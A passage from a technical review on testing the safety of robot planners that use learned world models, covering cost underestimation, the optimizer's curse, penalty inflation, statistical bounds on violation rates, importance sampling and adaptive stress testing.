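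The cost head doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap. On 8m, its estimated bias was under 1 per cent of the realised cost, while the estimated bias in the predicted remaining cost had the right sign to explain the gap in all three runs. But the estimates don't match the size of the gap. Over 14 steps, the 8m estimate comes to about 0.8, more than twice the measured 0.35, and the HalfCheetah estimates come to 0.002, a tenth of the measured 0.020. The formula is exact, so the mismatch comes from the estimates, which used stored training data instead of the policy's own path and a cost critic in place of *V̂*.

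The measured gap is also approximate, because the realised and imagined costs cover slightly different situations. The realised cost is averaged over whole episodes, whereas the imagined runs started from situations sampled from stored data. A paired-candidate test would remove this difference by starting the real and imagined runs from the same saved state.

### Setting the cost weight from imagined or measured cost

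A bias of this size matters if the training procedure uses imagined costs to decide how cautious the agent should be. Suppose imagined cost is always two-thirds of true cost, and the procedure adjusts λ until imagined cost equals a limit of 25. The true cost is then 37.5. SafeDreamer sets λ from imagined cost when it trains a policy in imagination. CA-MAMBA instead uses the measured cost of real episodes, so if λ settles, the true average cost is within the limit.

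Shmueli and Shperberg tested both methods in CA-MAMBA, along with fixed multipliers. The table gives the average cost per episode at the end of training. HalfCheetah with λ fixed at 1 had two sets of three runs at each limit.

| How λ was set | 8m, limit 0 | Final λ on 8m | HalfCheetah, limit 5 | HalfCheetah, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From imagined cost | 2.49 | 0.22 | 29.1 | 87.0 |
| From measured cost | 2.05 | 0.54 | 18.2 | 16.6 |
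| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.6 and 2.4 | 2.7 and 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 0 | 473.7 | 399.5 |

Runs driven by measured cost had a lower average cost than those driven by imagined cost in all three comparisons, but the difference is fairly clear only for HalfCheetah at a limit of 25, where just one of the three imagined-cost runs ended within the limit. On 8m, the difference was about as large as the variation between runs. At a limit of 5, two of the three imagined-cost runs complied, compared with one of the three measured-cost runs, so the third imagined-cost run must account for much of their 29.1 average.

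Fixing λ at 1 gave lower costs than both methods. The adjusted multipliers' main problem was that they rose too slowly, whichever signal they used. The result also shows that predicted costs can be useful even when they are too low. The policy update depends on which actions the model predicts will have higher costs than others, and halving every prediction would not change that order. A planner with a hard cost limit lacks this protection because it compares the predicted cost itself with the limit.

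Raising λ in response to measured cost doesn't help if the cost head misses a hazard entirely. In an example from the same paper, a safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and an unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1, but the cost head predicts a cost of 0 for both. Each time the agent chooses the unsafe action, the measured violation raises λ. Because λ multiplies a predicted cost of 0, the unsafe action still scores higher, and λ keeps rising without changing the agent's behaviour.

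### How a search finds underestimates

Even when a model's cost predictions are right on average for every candidate plan, they can be too low on average for the plan that the planner selects. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on a driving planner, calls this the optimizer's curse, an effect that Smith and Winkler described in 2006.

If 100 candidates have the same true cost, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the lowest of the 100 predictions is on average about 2.5σ too low. The average error is about 1.5σ with 10 candidates and 3.2σ with 1,000. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans? (2026)* gives the rule that, for a large number *L* of nearly tied candidates, this error grows like σ√(2 ln *L*).

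Suppose each of the 100 candidates has a true cost of 2, the safety limit is 1, and σ is 0.5. The predicted cost of any given candidate falls below the limit only 2.3 per cent of the time, but there is a 90 per cent chance that this happens for at least one of the 100. A planner that filters by predicted cost will then choose one of those candidates, because no others pass, and violate the limit.

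Real candidates differ in true cost, which weakens the effect. If true costs vary as much as the errors do, and also follow a bell curve, the lowest of 100 predictions is about 3.5σ below the average. Half of that difference comes from lower true cost and half from error. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) gives a similar analysis and concludes that when errors are large, a bigger search mostly lowers the predicted cost. Its proofs assume that the candidates don't depend on the errors. The cross-entropy method breaks this assumption because each round draws new candidates near those with the lowest predicted costs in the previous round, including any whose predictions were low because of error.

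An error that all candidates share can't change which one ranks first. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, between 35 and 83 per cent of the variance in cost errors came from a constant for each starting state, which raised or lowered the predictions for all candidates equally. If half the variance is shared, the lowest of 100 predictions is about 1.8σ too low relative to the other candidates, instead of 2.5σ. But for a planner with a cost limit, a shared underestimate can be worse, since it can bring every dangerous candidate under the limit at once.

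Two experiments show the effect of more search, although neither measured a safety cost. *CriticJEPA* (2026) examined a planner that repeatedly adjusts its actions to lower the predicted distance to a goal. Over 720 planning decisions, the predicted distance kept falling during 90 rounds of adjustment, but the average underestimate of the actual distance nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7, and most of the extra search improved the prediction without improving the outcome.

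In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), planners used scorers trained on preference labels. Searching harder reduced the true return on every task except one, in which a robot opens a window. Ordinary accuracy checks did not predict this. A scorer for a drawer task was right on 88 per cent of held-out comparisons, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. A scorer for a hopping robot had a correlation of only 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals. A cost head's accuracy on stored data could be misleading in the same way.

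### Why underestimates do more harm than overestimates

An overestimate usually makes a planner avoid a candidate, and an underestimate makes it more likely to execute one. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, express this asymmetry as an inequality. Their "cost" is the distance between a plan's final latent and the goal. If *D*(*u*) is the true cost of plan *u* and *D̂*(*u*) is the predicted cost, the planner selects the plan *û* with the lowest *D̂*, while the best plan is *u*\*. Then

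$$D(\hat u) - D(u^*) \;\le\; \underbrace{\hat D(u^*) - D(u^*)}_{\text{overestimate of the best plan}} + \underbrace{\sup_u \max\big(0,\; D(u) - \hat D(u)\big)}_{\text{largest underestimate of any plan}}.$$

A bad plan with a deceptively low predicted cost has been called a "hole". One hole is enough to mislead the planner, however accurate the model is elsewhere.

They also state, too strongly, that only underestimates affect the result. The first term of their own inequality shows that overestimates can too. Suppose the best plan has a true cost of 1 but a predicted cost of 3, while another plan has a true and predicted cost of 2. The planner chooses the second plan, which has a true cost 1 higher than the best plan's, although the model underestimated neither. The claim is more accurate for a hard safety limit, because if the planner executes only plans that it predicts to be within the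 limit, every violation involves an underestimate. Overestimating the cost of a safe plan can still make the robot slow or leave it without an acceptable plan.

A model's errors can be hard to find by testing it on stored data, because the planner may reach situations that the data doesn't contain. If the planner visits each kind of situation at most 20 times as often as it appears in the data, the model's mean squared error under the planner is at most 20 times its error on the data. There is no such limit if the planner reaches situations absent from the data, where even a model that predicts every recorded transition perfectly could be badly wrong. For a safety test, this is a reason to be suspicious of a model trained mostly on careful driving, which contains few examples of what happens inside a hazard.

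You, Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in the block-pushing task Push-T. Three models trained in the same way had similar prediction losses, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but their planners' success rates ranged from 78 to 92 per cent. Across all runs on Push-T and a navigation task, the rank correlation with success was 0.024 for prediction loss and 0.62 for a measure of accuracy in situations the planner could reach. These figures are uncertain because each setting had three runs, and choosing models by the accuracy measure did not work better than choosing them by their success rate.

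### Violations that the model had flagged

A planner can also violate a constraint after its model has correctly predicted the danger. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, by Samuel Younger, contains many such cases. Younger trained latent world models on recorded runs of SafetyPointGoal1 and SafetyPointGoal2, using lidar and other sensor readings instead of images. Instead of a cost head, each model had a barrier network that predicted the robot's distance to the nearest violation.

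The planner subtracts a safety margin from the predicted distance to a hazard to get the clearance. A plan satisfies the barrier condition if no step uses up more than 5 per cent of the remaining clearance. With a margin of 0.2 metres, a robot one metre from a hazard has a clearance of 0.8 metres, so its next step may bring it at most 4 centimetres closer. Younger compared two planners that only sample plans with a third that refines a sampled plan by solving a series of simpler optimisation problems. All three replanned after every action, and an episode ended at the first violation.

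The barrier was a good warning of violations when the margin was at least 0.1 metres and plans were ten steps long. A violation followed within ten steps for 0.04 per cent of plans that met the barrier and 3 per cent of plans that failed it. Depending on the planner, 93 to 98 per cent of violations came after a plan that had failed the barrier. The refining planner had 12 violations without such a warning in 720 episodes.

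Even so, in the main comparison, 21 per cent of the refining planner's episodes and 25 per cent of each sampling planner's ended in a violation. When a planner found no plan that met the barrier, it executed the best one it had, because there was no fallback controller to stop the robot or steer it away. Most of these episodes broke the first claim in LeCun's guardrail argument, that the planner selects only plans within the limit. Fixing this requires a fallback controller. Hidden underestimation, which produces false-safe candidates, breaks the second claim, that the predictions are right, and fixing it requires better predictions or a larger margin.

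The warnings don't rule out hidden underestimation, though. An overly optimistic plan could have brought the robot to a place from which no safe plan existed, and the violation would still count as flagged if a warning came within the last ten steps. The barrier is also stricter than a prediction of no violation, because it includes a margin and a limit on how quickly the robot may approach, so its good record comes partly from caution rather than accuracy alone. Because the planners executed only the first action of each plan, the study doesn't establish whether the rest of a plan would have been safe. A paired-candidate test could settle all three questions.

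The results without a margin suggest that underestimated costs were a problem. On SafetyPointGoal1, the refining planner found a plan that satisfied the barrier condition on at least 97 per cent of steps, yet 57 per cent of its episodes ended in a violation. A margin of 0.5 metres cut this to 7 per cent, but the return also fell.

Larger margins did not always reduce violations. On SafetyPointGoal2, which has more obstacles, margins of 0.1 and 0.2 metres reduced violations from 37 to 13 per cent of episodes, but a margin of 0.5 metres raised them to 43 per cent. The 0.5-metre margin was so strict that on 26 per cent of steps the planner found no plan near its current one that met the barrier, and it acted anyway.

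### Inflating the predicted cost

Instead of using the same margin everywhere, a planner can add more to the predicted cost where the model is less certain. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method of this kind called CAP. For state *s* and action *a*, it replaces the predicted cost with

$$c(s,a) + \kappa\, u(s,a),$$

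where *u* measures the model's uncertainty and κ sets how much to add.

In the earlier example with 100 candidates, adding 2.5σ, or 1.25, to every prediction would reduce the chance of accepting any of the dangerous candidates from 90 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. But the planner would also reject a candidate with a true cost of 0 about 69 per cent of the time. Raising κ makes the planner less likely to accept a dangerous candidate but more likely to reject a safe one.

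CAP tunes κ from the true cost of each episode:

$$\kappa_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \kappa + \alpha\,(J_c - C)\big),$$

where *J_c* is the episode's true cost, *C* is the limit and α sets the size of the adjustment. If the limit is 10, the true cost is 14 and α is 0.1, κ rises by 0.4. It falls when the true cost is below the limit. If the limit is 0, κ can never fall, because costs can't be negative.

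Ma and colleagues tested CAP on a single-agent version of HalfCheetah with a speed limit and on Car-Racing, where a planner drives from images and must never skid. They trained for about 100 episodes on HalfCheetah and 200 on Car-Racing, and counted the episodes that exceeded the cost limit.

| κ | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah violating episodes | Car-Racing return | Car-Racing violating episodes |
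|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 80.0 | 26.9 | 184.0 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 70.0 | 35.4 | 149.0 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 0 | 6.2 | 30.3 |
| 10 | −37 | 0 | 1.0 | 52.0 |
| Tuned by CAP | 1,456 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 93.3 |

Tuning κ nearly eliminated violations on HalfCheetah and kept most of the return. On Car-Racing it halved the violations compared with no inflation, but nearly half the episodes still contained one. A fixed κ of 1 was safer on both tasks but achieved a lower return. More violations are expected with tuning, because the rule raises κ only after an episode has exceeded the limit.

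### Does CAP's guarantee hold?

Ma and colleagues also proved that inflation guarantees safety if *u* is at least as large as the model's transition error for every state and action. In that case, if β is an upper bound on the total future cost from any state, adding γβ*u* to the predicted cost at every step gives a total at least as high as the policy's true cost. A policy that meets the limit with this addition therefore also meets it in reality.

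For an environment with a finite number of states, they give a formula for a large enough *u*:

$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)} \ln \frac{4\,|S|\,|A|}{\delta}},$$

where |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, *n*(*s*,*a*) is the number of times the data contains action *a* in state *s*, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.

The requirement is hard to meet even in the smallest test, a grid with 64 squares and four actions. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives *u* ≈ 8.9/√*n*. A transition error can't exceed 1, so the formula isn't useful until the agent has tried an action about 80 times from the same square. Getting *u* down to 0.1 would take about 8,000 tries for each of the 256 square-action pairs, or roughly two million steps, and the experiment collected only 15,000.

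Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty is so conservative that the problem may have no solution. In the grid experiment, they used κ/√*n* instead and tuned κ. This version had no violations in 100 random grids, compared with an average of 10.2 violating policies out of 30 without inflation. The theorem doesn't cover a penalty that the agent lowers whenever it has been safe, so although they present the result as support for the theorem, it is better evidence that the tuning works in small grids.

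The larger experiments depart further from the theorem. On HalfCheetah, *u* came from the spread that five neural networks predicted for the next state, and on Car-Racing from the disagreement between five networks. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same error while predicting little spread, which makes *u* small where it should be large. The planner will also tend to find these cases, because it now favours candidates whose uncertainty the model underestimates.

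The theorem also assumes that the cost function is known, whereas the larger experiments used a learned cost network. This matters in Safety-Gymnasium, where hazards don't affect the robot's motion. A model could predict the robot's path through a hazard with almost no uncertainty while its cost network missed the hazard. CAP would then add almost nothing to a predicted cost that was too low, because the amount it adds depends on uncertainty about motion.

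A paired-candidate test can check whether *u* is a good warning signal. For each replayed candidate whose cost the model underestimated, the experimenter divides the gap between true and predicted cost by the candidate's total uncertainty. If the largest ratio is 3, a κ of 3 would have covered every underestimate in the set. Conformal calibration similarly uses measured errors to set a margin with a stated error rate. The experimenter must separately count candidates that violate the constraint despite almost no uncertainty, because no reasonable κ would have caught them. The experimenter then has to repeat the test with the new κ, as after any change to the model.

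## How many trials a safety claim needs

A planner that enters a hazard in one episode out of fifteen has a 13 per cent chance of completing 30 episodes without entering any. A report of a test with no violations must therefore state the highest violation rate that is still plausible given that result.

### What a clean run rules out

If every trial has the same probability *p* of a violation and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound:

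$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

At any higher rate, a clean run of this length would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 96 | 3.1% |
| 288 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

With about 30 or more trials, the bound is close to 3/*n*, so a claim ten times stronger needs ten times as many trials.

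Some published bounds are two-sided. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a lower bound of 83.2 per cent on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials, so the failure rate could be as high as 16.8 per cent. The formula above gives 13.9 per cent because it is one-sided, whereas the survey's interval leaves 2.5 per cent at each end. A safety claim needs only the upper bound on the violation rate, but the report should specify whether that bound is one-sided or comes from a two-sided interval.

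Pooling trials from different settings weakens the claim. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) reports 288 simulated parking episodes without a violation, 96 in each of three settings. The 1.0 per cent upper bound on the violation rate applies to the average of the three settings, and the rate in any one of them could be as high as 3.1 per cent.

### Allowing for a few violations

A test that permits no violations will fail many good robots, but an experimenter can instead permit a few and run more trials. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give the exact bound on the violation rate after *k* violations in *n* trials, which is the highest rate that would still give a 5 per cent chance of *k* or fewer violations. The table applies this bound to a claim that the violation rate is below 1 per cent.

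| Violations allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

A robot whose true rate is half the permitted one will probably fail all four tests. To pass reliably, it needs a true rate several times lower than the permitted one.

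The experimenter must choose a row before starting. If a team plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 whenever it sees exactly one violation, a robot with a true violation rate of 1 per cent has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing, not 5. Sequential tests allow early stopping without this increase, and *Physical AI* cites one that reduced the number of trials by up to 32 per cent. For tests that stop early, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) advises reporting a confidence sequence, which remains valid whenever the test stops, instead of an interval designed for a fixed number of trials.

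For estimating a rate, the usual choice is the Wilson interval. With *p̂* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The simpler textbook interval, *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), has zero width when there are no violations and can extend below zero when there are few. The Wilson interval does neither, but it can be very wide. Four violations in 30 episodes give an interval of 5.3 to 29.7 per cent, and one violation in 10 episodes gives 2 to 40 per cent. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots, recommends running at least 100 episodes of a task before drawing any conclusion about it.

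### Comparing planners on the same layouts

Two planners tested on different layouts may get different results because one of them drew easier layouts. Giving both planners the same layouts, starting states and random seeds removes much of this chance variation. Suppose they both run on the same 200 layouts:

| | B violates | B stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **A violates** | 30 | 15 |
| **A stays safe** | 5 | 150 |

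On the same set of layouts, planner A violates a constraint on 45 and planner B on 35. Only the 20 layouts where their outcomes differ help show which planner is safer, and A violates on 15 of these and B on 5. If the planners were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time. Treating the results as two unrelated samples would raise that figure to 21 per cent, and the difference would look like chance.

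Small differences take many trials to confirm, even when the trials are paired. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, 240 pairs were too few to confirm a difference of about four points between planners. *Physical AI* calculates that unpaired tests need about 356 trials per robot to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 70 per cent.

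### Why a step is not a trial

Steps within an episode are correlated, because they share a layout and a robot that is in a hazard at one step is usually still there at the next. Counting 30 clean episodes of 1,000 steps as 30,000 independent clean trials would therefore overstate the evidence, by suggesting that fewer than 0.01 per cent of steps are violations. Thirty clean episodes can't rule out that one episode in eleven contains a 40-step visit to a hazard, which would make 0.36 per cent of all steps violations.

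Candidates replayed from the same saved state have the same problem. If *m* results have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth only

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent results. With ρ = 0.1, 500 candidates from one state are worth about ten, and adding more can never take the figure above ten. It is better to replay fewer candidates from many more episodes. To calculate an interval, the experimenter can repeatedly resample whole episodes, keeping all the results from each episode together. This doesn't work when there are no violations, because every resample is then clean too.

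What counts as an independent trial depends on the claim. *LEAF* (2026) tested robot-controlling AI models on 120 task instances, three variations on each of 40 tasks, so its comparisons group the instances by task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes a similar point that the number of objects, not the number of attempts, matters for claims about unseen objects. By the same logic, a claim about a training method needs many separately trained models, since a thousand episodes with one model are evidence about that model only.

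### Violations per episode, kilometre or close approach

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Here are two hypothetical robots:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 100 | 100 |
| Distance travelled | 2,000 m | 200 m |
| Approaches within 0.5 m of a hazard | 400 | 20 |
| Violations | 10 | 5 |
| Violations per 100 episodes | 10 | 5 |
| Violations per kilometre | 5 | 25 |
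| Violations per 100 approaches | 2.5 | 25 |

Robot B has half as many violations per episode but ten times as many per approach. It seems to be worse near hazards but to approach them less often because it hardly moves. The rate per approach doesn't measure how well a robot keeps its distance from hazards. Reporting all three rates avoids having to choose one.

The chance of a violation in an episode also depends on the episode's length. A robot with a constant 0.1 per cent chance of a first violation at each step violates in 10 per cent of 100-step episodes and 63 per cent of 1,000-step episodes. If violations occur independently, the upper bound on the rate per kilometre after *D* kilometres without a violation is about 3/*D*. Ten kilometres without a violation would support a claim of fewer than 0.3 violations per kilometre.

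### Counting false-safe candidates

Unlike the violation rate, which describes what the robot did, the false-safe rate describes the plans its planner accepted. Estimating it requires enough accepted plans that turn out to be unsafe.

Suppose a replay test has 9,000 independent accepted candidates, and nine violate the constraint. The false-safe rate is 0.1 per cent, with a Wilson interval from 0.05 to 0.19 per cent. The interval is wide for such a large test because the relative standard error depends on the number of unsafe candidates, *k*, and is about 1/√*k*. With nine unsafe candidates, the error is 33 per cent. Reducing it to 10 per cent takes 100 unsafe candidates, which at this rate means replaying about 100,000 accepted ones. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that estimating a small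 probability *p* with relative error ε takes about 1/(*p*ε²) trials.

The share of dangerous candidates that the planner accepts is calculated from the dangerous candidates alone. If a test contains 30 independent dangerous candidates and the planner rejects them all, the one-sided 95 per cent confidence bound means that share could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. Adding 10,000 safe candidates to the test would not lower the bound.

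### Importance sampling

Ordinary testing becomes expensive when failures are rare. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, tested a simulated four-legged robot that failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, or once in 2,800. Importance sampling tests dangerous scenarios more often than they would normally occur, then gives each result a weight that corrects for this:

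$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{P(s_i)}{q(s_i)}.$$

Here *vᵢ* is 1 if trial *i* contains a violation and 0 otherwise, *P*(*sᵢ*) is the probability of the trial's scenario under normal conditions, and *q*(*sᵢ*) is the scenario's probability of being selected in the test.

Suppose 1 per cent of layouts have a narrow gap between hazards, and the experimenter raises their share of the test to half.

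| | Narrow layouts | Open layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal share | 1% | 99% |
| Share of the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Trials | 500 | 500 |
| Violations | 50 | 0 |

The estimated violation rate is (50 × 0.02 + 0 × 1.98)/1,000 = 0.1 per cent. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary trials would produce about one violation, and it would take about 53,000 ordinary trials to match the estimate's standard error.

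That comparison overstates the benefit of importance sampling, because the standard error is calculated as if the violation rate on open layouts were zero. Five hundred trials there without a violation are consistent with a rate as high as 0.6 per cent, six times the estimate for all layouts combined. A single violation on an open layout would have tripled the estimate. Importance sampling can measure a known weakness with fewer trials, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to find failures in places nobody suspected. If *q* is zero for some scenario, the test can't detect failures there.

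The weights also invalidate the ordinary binomial bounds. Dietrich and colleagues keep some normal sampling in the test, which limits the largest weight to *W*, and prove that with probability at least 1 − β the true rate is no more than

$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\,W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)},$$

where *V̂* is the sample variance of the weighted results. For the layout example, with β = 0.05, the bound is 1.8 per cent. This is 18 times the estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the last term. That term shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, so the method pays off in larger tests. In a simulated braking task, the bound approached the true failure rate faster than the ordinary binomial bound did.

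O'Kelly and colleagues tested driving software on a simulated highway with five other vehicles. An algorithm learned which starting positions, speeds and driving styles led to near-collisions. Sampling those conditions more often produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling.

These figures exclude the simulations used to learn where to sample. For software that drove mainly by lidar, learning took 500,000 simulations. The next 100,000 estimated the rarest event about as precisely as 160,000 ordinary simulations would have, so learning took more simulations than it saved unless the team could reuse what the algorithm had learned. The results were better for software that drove from camera images, where 20,000 simulations for learning and 50,000 for testing were as precise as roughly 180,000 to 320,000 ordinary ones for the rarest event. For the most common event in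 the comparison, importance sampling was no more precise than ordinary sampling.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most probable way to make a system fail, without estimating how often it fails. The experimenter defines possible disturbances, such as sensor errors, and assigns them probabilities. A reinforcement learning agent then chooses the disturbances while the system under test responds normally. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

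$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_t \in E,$$

where *a* is a disturbance, *s* is a state of the simulation and *E* is the set of failures.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied AST to a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the AST agent added errors to that vehicle's position as the truck perceived it. The agent received more reward for more probable errors. If the episode ended without a collision, it received a penalty that grew with the closest distance between the vehicles.

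In 2,000 episodes with random sensor errors, the truck never crashed. After 1,000 training episodes, the AST agent caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 episodes. The agent chose the errors, so this figure does not estimate how often the truck would crash. The random episodes put an upper bound of 0.15 per cent on the crash rate under that model of sensor error.

The agent also failed to find the most probable failures. Warner and colleagues tested a second method, DiFS, which trains a generative model on the error sequences that bring the vehicles closest together. DiFS caused only nine collisions in 300 episodes, but the errors behind them were far more probable than those AST found. Four of the nine were unavoidable given the truck's brakes, and the planner could have prevented the other five. AST's collisions also tended to follow a single pattern. Corso, Du and colleagues had already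 found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) that AST tends to produce unavoidable failures and to repeat the same kinds.

To adapt AST to a world-model planner, an experimenter could reward the agent when the planner predicts that its chosen plan is safe but the simulator logs a violation. The experimenter can then use the failures the agent finds to decide where to concentrate importance sampling, and estimate the failure rate from fresh trials. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a version that searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which would suit comparing a planner before and after a change to its cost head. If the search finds no failures, the clean-trial bound doesn't apply, because the agent did not choose its trials at random.

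### Writing the pass criterion before the test

A criterion chosen after the results are in can nearly always be set so that the robot passes. The criterion also needs a minimum level of task success, or a robot that never moves will pass. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) warns that rejecting actions aggressively reduces collisions but leaves robots stuck more often. He et al. count a stuck robot as a failure, which keeps a motionless robot from passing but combines falls and delays in one number. Kim et al. use three clearer categories: success, unsafe, and safe failure, in which the robot breaks no rule but doesn't finish the task.

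A criterion for SafetyPointGoal1 might read:

- **Constraint:** the robot's centre never comes within 0.2 metres of a hazard's centre, checked at every physics step.
- **Horizon:** a full episode of 1,000 control steps, including any in which the planner finds no acceptable plan.
- **Tolerated rate:** fewer than 1 per cent of episodes contain a violation.
- **Confidence:** 95 per cent, one-sided, from 473 episodes with at most one violating episode.
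- **Conditions:** a new random layout from the standard generator for each episode, with the model, planner settings and camera fixed in advance.
- **Task success:** the robot reaches at least five goals in at least 400 of the 473 episodes.

With 400 successes, the true success rate is above 81 per cent at the same level of confidence. A robot has to meet both requirements, so one whose true rate falls short on either has at most about a 5 per cent chance of passing.

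This criterion tests only the robot's behaviour. To test the planner's predictions too, the experimenter can replay one accepted plan from each episode, picked at random from the decisions where a hazard was within reach. If all 473 episodes contain such a plan and at most one of the replayed plans is false-safe, the false-safe rate for such plans is below 1 per cent with the same confidence.

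## Reading safety predictions from video-trained latent models

DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC, JEPA-WM and LeWorldModel plan towards a goal image and don't predict constraint violations. An experimenter therefore has to add a component that estimates danger from the latents before running a paired-candidate test.

### Training and planning in four latent models

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains only a predictor and keeps its encoder fixed. The encoder, DINOv2, had already been trained on a large collection of images. It divides an image into patches and outputs a vector for each patch, and these vectors together form the image's latent. The predictor takes the latents of a few recent frames and the robot's actions, and outputs the next latent. Training reduces the squared difference between that output and the encoder's latent for the real next frame. The training data are recordings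 of images and actions, with no rewards or safety labels.

V-JEPA 2-AC does much the same with video. Its encoder learned by filling in missing parts of clips. The developers then froze it and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. Some of the recorded attempts failed, but the training did not use this information. JEPA-WM also combines a pretrained visual encoder with a predictor that takes actions into account, according to *VJEPA* (2026).

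LeWorldModel uses no pretrained encoder. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained the encoder and predictor together on recordings of each task. This creates a risk called collapse. If the encoder gave every image the same latent, the predictor would always be right and the model would be useless. The training loss therefore has two terms:

$$\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

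The first is the prediction error. The second is computed by projecting a whole batch of latents *Z* onto many random directions. It grows when the distribution of the projections departs from a bell curve, as it would if all the latents were identical.

| Model | Encoder | What the predictor learns from |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Pretrained on images, then frozen | Recordings of the task's environment |
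| V-JEPA 2-AC | Pretrained on video, then frozen | Under 62 hours of robot-arm recordings |
| JEPA-WM | Pretrained on visual data | Recordings with actions |
| LeWorldModel | Learned from scratch | Recordings of the task's environment |

To plan, DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and LeWorldModel score a candidate by the squared distance between its last predicted latent and *z_g*, the latent of the goal image:

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2,$$

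and V-JEPA 2-AC adds up absolute differences instead. These models are differentiable, so a planner could follow the gradient of *C*, as LeCun proposes. Zhou and colleagues tried this with DINO-WM and found that the cross-entropy method worked better.

*C*, which the papers often call a cost, does not measure safety. Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. One candidate plan goes around a person's hand and another hits it, but both get the same score because they end with the same scene in front of the camera.

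### Ways to add a predicted cost

The simplest addition is a failure classifier. The experimenter runs the robot in a simulator, uses the log to label each image as a violation or not, and trains a small network to predict the label from the image's latent. The network gives a probability of violation for each predicted latent of a candidate plan, and the sum of these probabilities is the plan's predicted number of violations. The classifier needs examples of failure, which recordings of careful operation lack. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* gets them by running a deliberately under-trained policy, and about 12 per cent of its examples are failures.

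A distance probe predicts how far the robot is from the nearest hazard. Every image has such a distance, so safe recordings can help train the probe, although they don't show what the inside of a hazard looks like. A motion probe predicts where the robot will be, and ordinary code checks that path against a map of the hazards.

A user can also specify a hazard with a photograph. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) did this with DINO-WM and a real robot arm that swept sweets across a table. The user supplied a picture of the sweets in a forbidden place, and the system measured how similar each latent was to the picture's latent. Similarity between raw DINOv2 latents predicted danger poorly, so Agrawal and colleagues trained a small network on 300 labelled recordings to extract the relevant features. In a simulated driving task with a different world model, adding such a network raised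 the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states) from 75.5 to 94.2 per cent. Latents from a pretrained encoder evidently aren't enough to identify danger reliably without labels.

These additions judge only the steps that the planner looks at. A car one metre from a wall that needs two metres to stop has not yet hit anything, and a classifier would call it safe. A safety value function estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure:

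$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\}.$$

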